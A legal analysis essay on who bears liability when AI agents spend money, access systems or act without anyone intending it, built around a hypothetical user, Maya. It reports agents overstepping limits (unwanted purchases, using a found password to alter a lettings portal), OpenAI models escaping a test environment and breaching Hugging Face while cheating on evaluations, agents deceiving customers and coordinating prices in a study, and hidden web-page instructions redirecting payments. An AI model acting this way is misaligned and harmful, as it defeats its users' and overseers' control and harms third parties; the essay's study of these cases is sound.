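Maya's three purchases don't fit easily into either category. Suppose her agent read an email in which she complained about damp, and bought a dehumidifier for £180. It spent £140 on a year's supply of cleaning products because a shop had discounted them. Then it ordered made-to-measure blinds for £150 after she told a friend she was sleeping badly. It paid with the debit card she had given it, and the total of £470 was under her £500 cap. The shops delivered what the agent ordered, but Maya didn't want any of the items.

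### Regulation E and the borrowed card

In the United States, Regulation E covers most debit card payments and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that "a person other than the consumer" initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning it is missing loses at most $50 to such transfers. Waiting longer can cost her $500 or more.

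The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, meaning a card, a code or another way into the account. The exclusion lasts until she tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, it applies even if a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave them. If Maya lent her nephew the card for $20 of groceries and he bought $300 headphones, she would bear the whole loss. Under agency law he probably had no authority to buy the headphones, but Regulation E puts that risk on the person who handed over the card. Beliūnas (2026) writes in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that sharing a password with an AI agent likewise transfers liability to the customer.

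Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised only if it was initiated by a person who is not the consumer and did not receive the card from the consumer. A person is a natural person or an organisation, so software is not a person. If the agent is merely Maya's tool, she probably initiated the payments herself and so bears the loss. If the company that runs the agent initiated them, she still bears the loss, because the company counts as a person and she gave it her card.

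She would have a better argument if the agent had used a different card number it found in an old email, because she never handed that card over. The same is true if a criminal had hidden instructions on a web page that made the agent send him money. The criminal is a person, and the official commentary does not treat a card obtained by fraud as furnished. Her bank would reply that she furnished the card to the agent, which then made the transfer. The regulation doesn't clearly resolve that dispute.

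Regulation E does require the consumer's written and signed authorisation for one kind of standing instruction, which covers transfers that recur at "substantially regular intervals", such as gym membership fees. The authorisation can be electronic. If the amount varies, the consumer must normally receive notice ten days before the payment. An agent that shops whenever it detects a need doesn't pay at regular intervals, so Maya would not get that notice.

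The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights only, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for others. A federal appeals court held the company liable because it had voluntarily given him the card, which made him appear to have authority. A cardholder who gives an AI agent her card number with private limits on its use is in much the same position.

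### One payment or a series of payments

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 implemented the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). Under both, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must consent in the form agreed with their bank. If they deny authorising a payment, a record that their card was used is not necessarily enough to prove that they authorised it.

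The rule about a series suits a standing order for rent, where the payer knows who will receive the money and roughly how much. Three purchases from three shops that Maya had not chosen may not form a series. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that a user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not specifically authorised any payment, so it is unclear what "unauthorised" would mean. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reaches a similar conclusion, because a user may state only an outcome, such as avoiding late fees, and leave the agent to decide how to achieve it.

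A court could avoid the question of what counts as a series by applying agency law. If the court was willing to treat software as a legal agent, and the software had authority to buy the blinds, its consent would count as Maya's. The cap does not settle whether it had that authority, just as a £500 limit on a teenager's card does not mean that the parents approve every purchase within it. An instruction to keep a household running and save money probably covers the cleaning products. The dehumidifier is debatable, since a tenant would usually report damp to the landlord first. The blinds are hard to justify, because they cost money, solve a problem Maya had only mentioned to a friend, and might not fit her next flat.

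Even if the payment for the blinds was unauthorised, Maya might not get a refund. A UK bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and customers have up to 13 months to report one. But a customer bears the whole loss if she broke the card's terms or failed to keep her security details safe, whether intentionally or through gross negligence. If the terms prohibited giving the card to an AI agent, the bank would say Maya broke them intentionally. She could reply that a term counts only if it is objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, and that a complete ban on agents is not proportionate. The bank's argument would fail if it had issued the card specifically for use by agents.

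UK credit cards also have a separate rule. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a cardholder normally isn't liable when someone who isn't acting as her agent uses the card, but the card company may make her liable if that person got the card with her consent. Section 75 of the Act lets her claim against the card company for goods that cost more than £100, but only if the seller broke the contract or misrepresented the goods. The blinds are exactly what the agent ordered, so section 75 doesn't help her.

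### Proof of identity for a set amount and payee

European and UK law also regulates how a payer proves her identity. Strong customer authentication requires independent factors from two of three categories: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the authentication must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates her approval.

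This comes very close to requiring an instruction for each task. An agent that buys blinds at two in the morning can't supply Maya's fingerprint. If it can read her text messages, it may be able to enter a one-time code, but the bank's system would record that she had approved £150 to a particular shop when she had seen neither the amount nor the shop's name. That record would be misleading evidence of her consent, and her bank might also treat letting the agent read the codes as a failure to keep them safe.

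Banks can skip the check for some payments, including repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee and payments they assess as low-risk. All three of Maya's purchases might have gone through as low-risk. The exemption removes only the requirement to prove identity, so the payer must still have consented.

Merchants can also start payments themselves. The customer authenticates once, when she gives a shop or subscription service permission to charge her card, and the merchant can then collect later payments without her. That works for a streaming service, but Maya's agent chose shops that had no such permission. The company behind the agent could solve this by becoming the merchant. Maya would authenticate once with the company, which would then buy from the shops and charge her card.

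Maya would then have a limited right to claim a refund within eight weeks. It applies if her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the merchant charged more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending and the circumstances. She would probably fail this test because she had set a cap of £500 and the agent spent £470. Not wanting the goods would not help her, because the test concerns only the amount charged.

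The EU is replacing most of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation that will apply directly in every member state. Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on it in November 2025, but the new rules have a long transition period, so PSD2 still governs Maya's payments if she lives in Dublin. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal would have let customers reverse merchant-initiated payments within eight weeks without giving a reason, as they can with direct debits. That would help Maya far more than a test based on the amount, though the merchant could still pursue her for the price if the purchase was binding.

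The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Treasury are considering whether payment rules need to change for agents, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. Pinsent Masons suggests regulators might split authorisation into stages, starting with the user's permission for the agent to act within specified limits.

### What a signed mandate records

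Banks could apply such rules more easily if they could see what the user had permitted. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The article reports on a November banking conference where speakers examined how to verify what shoppers had delegated.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records consent in mandates, which the user signs cryptographically so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. A user who is present for the purchase signs a "cart mandate" listing the exact items and price, while one who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" in advance. In Google's example, a user tells an agent to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale and sets limits on the price and timing. Once a purchase meets her conditions, the agent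 can create the cart mandate without her. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

In the first published version of the protocol, an intent mandate describes the purchase in ordinary language and has an expiry time. It can also restrict the agent to specific merchants or products, require that the goods be refundable, and state whether the user must confirm the basket.

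Suppose Maya had signed a mandate for returnable cleaning products from two named shops, at no more than £40 an order. The mandate would have blocked all three purchases. The dehumidifier is not a cleaning product, the £140 order is over the limit, and she can't return made-to-measure blinds.

She could instead have signed a mandate that read "keep my household running", with a limit of £500. Her signature would prove what she had written and when, but a court would still have to decide whether those words covered blinds. A mandate shows what a user agreed to only as precisely as its narrowest terms specify, and a user who wants an agent to notice things for her has a reason to keep those terms broad. The mandate also would not meet the European requirement to link authentication to an amount and payee, because neither is known when she signs. It could be good evidence of consent to a series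 of payments if legislators or courts accept that a series can include payees the user has not chosen.

Sellers are also waiting for clearer rules. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* asked merchants which party would be liable for a disputed £2,000 purchase by an agent, and it calls the question unresolved. It describes the merchants as willing to prepare but waiting to be told what to prepare for.

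### Who pays for the three purchases

Cancellation rights may help Maya more than payment law. Consumers who buy goods online in the UK or the EU can cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. If the seller did not tell Maya about this right, the period can be up to 12 months longer. She has the right whether she or her agent placed the order, so she doesn't have to prove that the agent exceeded its authority.

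She could return the dehumidifier and any cleaning products that are still returnable and recover up to £320, though she might have to pay the return postage. The right does not cover goods made to the consumer's specifications, so she would probably have to keep the blinds and lose £150. These purchases are easier to notice than the energy contract because three deliveries arrived at her door.

Since June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide an easily accessible function for withdrawing from a contract, which an agent could use as easily as a person could. A cautious agent might tell Maya about each delivery and offer to return it, although sellers would then bear the cost of the agent's bad guesses.

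The United States has no general federal right to cancel an online purchase. The federal cooling-off rule covers certain sales at a buyer's home or a temporary location, not ordinary internet shopping. An American buyer would depend on each shop's returns policy and any applicable state law.

| Payment | Was it authorised? | Who probably bears the loss at first | What cancellation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
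| US debit card | Probably, or excluded from protection because Maya furnished the card | Maya | No general right; shops may accept returns |
| US credit card | Probably, through apparent authority | Maya | The same |
| UK debit card | Unclear; the blinds are the weakest case | Maya, unless a purchase was unauthorised and sharing the card did not seriously breach its terms | Up to £320 back, less postage |
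| EU debit card | Unclear under PSD2, for the same reasons | The same as in the UK | The same, with an online withdrawal function |

Card networks also have chargeback schemes, under which the buyer's bank can reclaim a payment from the seller's bank. These schemes mainly cover fraud, missing goods and goods that don't match their description, and none of those categories fits an agent's misjudgement well.

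### Banks that keep agents out

Several banks have decided to restrict AI agents without waiting for the law. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can still give some services read-only access. Bank of America has restricted agents while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments they authorise, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase also said in October that it would block agents. Beliūnas adds Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley to the list.

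The banks also have commercial reasons to block agents. Albu reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. A customer who told an agent to "save money where you can" might find that very useful. A block therefore protects the bank's cheap deposits as well as protecting customers from some losses, and it is hard to know how much each reason mattered.

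Agents are also difficult to block if they look like customers. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that an agent currently presents the credentials its user shared, so it appears to the bank to be the user. They want agents to carry short-lived credentials that identify the user, the company that controls the agent and the scope of the agent's authority. A bank could then refuse requests that exceed that scope without blocking every agent.

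Wells Fargo has also changed its contract. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that the new terms, which took effect on 24 November, make customers responsible for their agents' actions, including mistakes. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes the clause, which treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification".

For Maya's three purchases, that clause would add little to Regulation E, which probably puts the loss on her anyway. The clause would matter more if a criminal took over her agent. But the Electronic Fund Transfer Act invalidates any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, so if the criminal's transfer meets the legal definition of unauthorised, the bank can't avoid a refund by calling it authorised in its terms. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reports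 that banks are telling customers they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or gets hacked. The banks' position is much easier to defend for a mistake than for a hack.

American regulators and courts may soon have to address this. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting liability to customers. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

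In Singapore, OCBC has blocked outside agents such as Muse from its banking services, and other banks discourage customers from using them (Koh and Chee, 2026, *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf*). A UK bank that wanted to do the same would have to consider the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm Freshfields (2026) asks whether the duty effectively requires banks to accommodate autonomous payments for customers who want them. A permanent total block would probably be harder to justify than a temporary one, especially once a bank could verify an agent's authority.

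### What the FCA expects

The FCA has so far asked firms to work out how to deal with agents instead of writing a rule on who bears the loss. Its work this year began with a review of AI in retail finance, led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, which reported in July. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review concluded that consumers must be able to give agents authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable. It also called for an "Agent ID" so that firms can tell who is acting, for whom and with what authority. The UK has no definition of an agent's identity, and the review identified a risk that separate industry standards would not work together.

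A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected no change to the Consumer Duty itself or to the rules that make senior managers personally accountable, but it expected the FCA to review, within three to six months, which activities need its authorisation. In October, Rusu's *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026) set out the FCA's next plans. The FCA intends to develop a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

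The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November, the day Meta launched Muse in the UK. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, gives the main points. A firm whose customers use agents should work out:

- how it will know that it is dealing with an agent
- what consents the customer has given
- what the agent may do
- how the customer can get help if something goes wrong

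Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. A bank that had answered these questions before Maya complained could resolve her complaint much faster. It would know, for example, whether she had limited her agent to certain shops. The FCA leaves the bank to decide what to do if she had set only a monthly cap.

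The FCA describes several ways for consumers to authorise an agent, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). The regulator therefore accepts that people may give agents standing authority over money. On 30 November, it published further material on good and poor practice, saying that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026). Maya's cap was clear, which suggests that firms should offer limits on what an agent buys as well as on how much it spends.

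The company behind Maya's agent might need authorisation from the FCA. Albu reports that activities such as payment services, credit broking and financial advice may require it, even if the business calls itself a technology provider. A licensed service that starts payments from Maya's bank account must have her explicit consent, according to an Addleshaw Goddard article on agents and open banking. It is less clear that a company needs a licence if its agent only types her card number into a shop's checkout page. Because products can change after launch, the FCA says it will keep assessing what agents do. It also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology providers and policymakers.

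### Whose goals the agent infers

So far, Maya's agent has made honest mistakes about what she wanted. But if its maker earns a 10% commission from the shop that sold the blinds, the maker gained £15 from the agent's inference that Maya needed them.

Undisclosed commissions are an old problem in sales, but they are harder to detect when an agent infers what the user wants. If Maya asks for the cheapest hotel in Leeds and the agent books an expensive one that pays the agent's maker a commission, she can look up other hotels. If she asked for nothing, the commission may have biased the agent's judgment that she needed to buy something. She could compare the blinds with cheaper ones and never discover that an agent without a commission would have bought none.

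Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent introduced in April 2025 that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a user's shopping history, preferences and audio data. The researchers argue that Amazon has an incentive to keep people in the app, collect data on purchases from its competitors and favour its advertising partners. Users do not learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, so they can't check whether it steers their purchases. Amazon's motive and this lack of disclosure are not evidence that it does.

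The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces UK consumer protection law and can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. In its statement on the launch of Muse, the CMA (2026) confirmed that this law applies to personal AI agents as it does to any other product. An agent must work as its supplier presents it to consumers. Suppliers must explain what different levels of access and autonomy could lead to, and their terms must not surprise consumers about who is responsible if something goes wrong. The CMA observes that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works and what its risks are.

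The CMA discussed Muse with Meta for several weeks before the launch, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA is still talking to Meta and will review how Muse works in practice. It advises users to start with the most limited mode, find out whether a permission is for one task or ongoing, and check their settings regularly. This advice is sensible, but following it takes the kind of attention that people buy an agent to avoid.

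Under these principles, Maya might have a complaint about her own agent. If the set-up screen described the £500 cap as a safety limit and didn't explain that the agent could buy things nobody had asked for, the company arguably left out information she needed. An undisclosed commission would strengthen the complaint. Consumer law would then provide a remedy for the misleading set-up even if the payments were authorised.

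In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC thinks consumers expect AI systems to aim for accurate, objective and useful answers, so a company may deceive them if it intentionally designs a system to pursue undisclosed objectives that differ from what they reasonably expect. Errors caused by the technology's limitations generally don't raise the same concern. A company can reduce its risk by disclosing such objectives prominently, but not by putting them in its terms of service.

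The FTC was mainly thinking of political bias and of state laws, including Colorado's AI law, that might lead developers to alter their systems' answers. Its theory fits a secret commission at least as well. Maya told her agent to save money, so she reasonably expects it to look after her finances, and a design that favours shops that pay commission would be an undisclosed objective. The proposal would not help her if the agent bought the blinds only because it misread her message about sleep.

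Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that a language model has no neutral starting point, because developers must choose how it behaves to make it useful. A government standard of accuracy would therefore, they say, favour some viewpoints and violate the First Amendment. They compare it to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer. They also argue that the proposal exceeds the FTC's powers, cannot override state laws, and is vague enough to let officials pressure developers informally.

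Those objections are strong when the product is a chatbot's answer to a political question, but weaker when an agent spends a customer's money, because ordering blinds is a commercial act and a court can find out whether the shop paid to get the order. The three groups accept that the FTC has ample authority over AI companies' billing, marketing claims and data practices. A narrower rule about undisclosed payments would avoid most of the constitutional problem. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's Endorsement Guidelines already call for disclosing connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation, though it is uncertain how regulators will apply them to agents that act alone.

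They doubt that disclosure is enough, because it works only if consumers have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. A user may never see the options an agent rejected. They propose a legal duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting in regulated sectors such as finance and healthcare. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. The companies could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. Certain high-stakes actions would also need the user's approval.

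Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to derive this duty from ordinary agency law, so it would come from new legislation or regulation. It would cover the commission on the blinds if legislators extended it to shopping. The approval requirement probably wouldn't have stopped a £150 purchase, because Genasci Smith and colleagues reject a general rule that a person must approve everything. They also expect private lawsuits to achieve little on their own, because users can't see the steering and each loses only a small amount. No one would sue over a £15 commission, but the agent's maker would earn £15 million if a million users each bought one set of blinds. They therefore want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, including financial damage and major departures from users' instructions. Maya's blinds would be a borderline case, because she gave no instruction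 about blinds.

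## Laws that require someone to have intended the act

Maya may have to pay for blinds she never wanted because she handed over her card and started her agent. That isn't enough for most serious crimes and some civil claims, which also depend on what a person meant or knew. When an agent chooses an act by itself, it is possible that nobody had the act in mind.

This matters most for the last thing Maya's AI agent did, which was to use a login it found in an email to change a record in the lettings firm's online portal. Suppose an employee of the firm had mistakenly forwarded Maya an email thread containing the employee's own password, and the AI agent used it to change Maya's boiler repair from "routine" to "urgent". If Maya had knowingly done this herself, she would almost certainly have committed an offence.

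### What hacking statutes require

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main American hacking law. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad reason.

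Victims can also sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), they must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer (practically any computer on the internet) without authorisation, obtained information as a result, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 explicitly requires both intent and knowledge. A person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if that access is unauthorised and the person knows this at the time. The person need not intend to access any particular computer. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and no consent from someone who does. The prosecution doesn't have to prove any loss.

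### Whether the account holder's permission is enough

*Amazon v Perplexity* is the leading American case on authorisation for AI agents. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can, with a customer's permission, shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity also declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

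Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes an earlier case, *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Facebook revoke Power Ventures' access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to access the site after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. On 9 March 2026 a district judge reached a similar result against Perplexity. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that she found Amazon had probably not authorised the access, whatever its customers had permitted, and granted a preliminary injunction. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) note that the injunction never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal.

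On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated it, becoming the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The customers had accessed them using the assistant, which the judges called "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and they applied the rule that courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

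Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has gone back to the district court.

The ruling leaves open whether an account holder's permission is enough. Because the judges decided that Perplexity had accessed nothing, they did not have to decide whether the customers' permission outweighs Amazon's refusal. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor who published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against the customers instead. *Van Buren* makes such claims harder to bring if a customer has only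 broken the terms of an account she is otherwise free to use, but the Ninth Circuit did not rule them out.

The decision may also not extend to an agent like Maya's. Ropes & Gray says the Comet assistant cannot operate without the user's direction. Shumaker, another law firm, notes that the court looked closely at the technical set-up, in which the browser and assistant run on the customer's own computer. Gemini Spark keeps working with the laptop closed, so it presumably runs on Google's servers. A court could find that the company operating such an agent, rather than the user, is entering the website, particularly if the user never mentioned that website. The facts would then be closer to *Power Ventures*, and the website's refusal would matter again.

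### The break-in at Hugging Face

At the June hearing, one of the *Perplexity* judges asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" (Stockopedia). ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) interprets the ruling to mean that an agent cannot itself "intentionally" access a computer. If so, a law that requires intent applies only if someone else intended the access, and an incident at OpenAI this summer shows how hard it can be to identify that person.

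In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that OpenAI employees did not direct or oversee the models' actions and were unaware of them for several days. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and that roughly 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. He described the break-in as an offshoot of the agents' larger effort to cheat on the tests (Liu, 2026, in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, also attributes the break-in to models resorting to misaligned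 strategies on hard tasks.

If an agent is a tool, as in *Perplexity*, then OpenAI fairly clearly accessed Hugging Face, because no customer was involved and OpenAI was the only user. Hugging Face had not given permission. The remaining question is whether OpenAI intended the access. It meant to test the models' hacking ability, but nobody there meant the models to enter another company's systems.

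Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at the same hearing on 30 September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would "read like a criminal indictment" (Johnson, 2026, in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The comparison works because American law generally makes a company criminally liable for what its employees do in their jobs when they act at least partly for its benefit, and treats an employee's intention as the company's. No such rule exists for software. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, Ohm accepted that agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but said civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to agents.

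Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Johnson explains that department policy requires prosecutors to have evidence that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagreed with Bailey, arguing that only the company behind the first such incident can say it didn't know, and that after several incidents, another is at least a knowing act.

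OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This is strong evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk before July, but weaker evidence of intention, because OpenAI could have known that models may escape without knowing, in July, that they were inside Hugging Face. Kajunju's argument has the same weakness, although it would become stronger with every incident a company failed to prevent.

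A court may soon have to consider part of this. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an injunction against further unauthorised access, not damages, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The California statute also covers a person who knowingly causes somebody else's computer to be accessed. That wording describes OpenAI's role better than "intentionally accesses" does, but the group would still have to establish what OpenAI knew. Hugging Face's chief executive has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead of suing (TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026)).

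### The letting agent's portal

Maya's position is much simpler under UK law, where she has committed no offence under section 1. She arguably caused a computer to perform a function by starting her agent, and she certainly meant it to get access to data. It doesn't matter that she never thought of the portal, because the intent need not be directed at a particular computer. But she didn't intend any unauthorised access, and she didn't know that the agent would use another person's password.

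Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act covers people who make data unreliable, whether intentionally or recklessly. Falsely marking a repair record "urgent" might qualify. But the defendant must also know that the act is unauthorised, so the section doesn't apply to Maya either.

Her position would change if the agent sent her a message explaining whose login it had used and she left it running with the password. The original act would still not be a crime, because the law requires knowledge at the time of the act, but the next login could be. This creates a poor incentive, since someone who mutes all notifications is safer from prosecution than someone who reads them. Courts can sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids the truth as knowing it, but muting an app because it sends too many messages hardly qualifies.

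The company that makes the agent is slightly more exposed to prosecution. Suppose it receives 50 complaints a month about agents using passwords they have found, and changes nothing. With a million users, another unauthorised login next month is virtually certain. English juries may infer that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. A prosecutor could argue that the company therefore intended the login, but the courts developed this rule mainly for murder cases with an identifiable act and victim, and they might be reluctant to apply it to a product's failure rate.

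The result would be different if the email had contained Maya's own tenant login. The lettings firm would have consented to her using the account, and if tenants can edit the field, changing it would not be hacking. UK courts have not decided whether consent given to Maya covers her software, which is the same problem as in *Perplexity*. In both versions, the absence of a crime does not determine who must pay to correct the record.

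### Prices that no person agreed on

Competition law has a similar difficulty with the word "agreement". *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?* (Nair, 2026) describes a May 2026 study from New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement that put autonomous agents in commercial simulations. Without any human instruction, the agents misrepresented product defects, invented company policies and coordinated prices. Nair infers from their reasoning traces, the text that models produce while working on a task, that the agents were "developing internal intent".

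Nair gives no figures for how often this happened and doesn't name the models, so the article is evidence only that such behaviour can occur in a simulation. The law also doesn't support the article's conclusion about intent. A trace that contains a plan to raise prices may help explain what the software did, but a court has to find intent in a person or a company.

Simpler programs had already raised prices without anyone telling them to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let pricing algorithms compete repeatedly in a simulated market. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them.

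Suppose that Maya's agent also sets the prices of the pottery she sells at weekends. It exchanges messages with the agent of another potter, Tom, and both raise the price of a mug from £22 to £28 without either potter knowing. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. In *Monsanto v Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court said this requires a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Maya and Tom made no such commitment. In *United States v Topkins* (2015), by contrast, an online poster seller pleaded guilty after agreeing on prices with competitors and writing software to carry out the agreement. The software made no difference because the people had already agreed.

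A reasonable argument for the opposite view starts from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of it. If the same exchange about a delivery of clay would have bound the potters, it seems odd to deny that it was a contract because it was about prices. This argument might work in a civil case but would probably fail in a criminal one, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v United States Gypsum* (1978) that intent is an element of a criminal antitrust offence. It also depends on the agents having exchanged messages. If they had only watched each other's prices and adjusted their own, American courts would usually find no agreement, just as they find none when human shopkeepers do the same.

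EU law is more flexible because it also prohibits "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching a full agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), an online booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. It also held that sending the message did not by itself prove that the agencies knew of it.

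*VM Remonts*, decided the same year, goes further by making a company liable for an outside contractor's collusion if the contractor was acting under its direction or control, if the company knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. The last condition doesn't require anyone to have known of the actual exchange. If a court treated an AI agent like a contractor, a business that let its agent message competitors about prices might meet this condition. Maya has a better defence, because a weekend potter is less likely to foresee that her software would exchange messages with Tom's.

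### False statements that nobody meant to make

Deception by an agent leaves a smaller gap in the law, since many rules against misleading customers don't depend on intent. Suppose Maya told a friend by email that one of her jugs leaks, and the agent advertised the jug as watertight. To commit fraud by false representation under the Fraud Act 2006, she would have to make a false statement dishonestly, know that it was or might be untrue, and intend to make a gain or cause a loss. Maya knew that the jug leaked, but she didn't know about the advertisement.

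English courts have refused to establish fraud by combining one person's knowledge with another person's statement. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about its structural problems, and an estate agent who did not know of them recommended it to a buyer. The buyer's claim for fraud failed because neither person had been dishonest. This reasoning is harder to apply when an AI agent that has read all of its user's email makes a false statement, because the knowledge and the statement are in the same system, although that system still isn't a person who can be dishonest.

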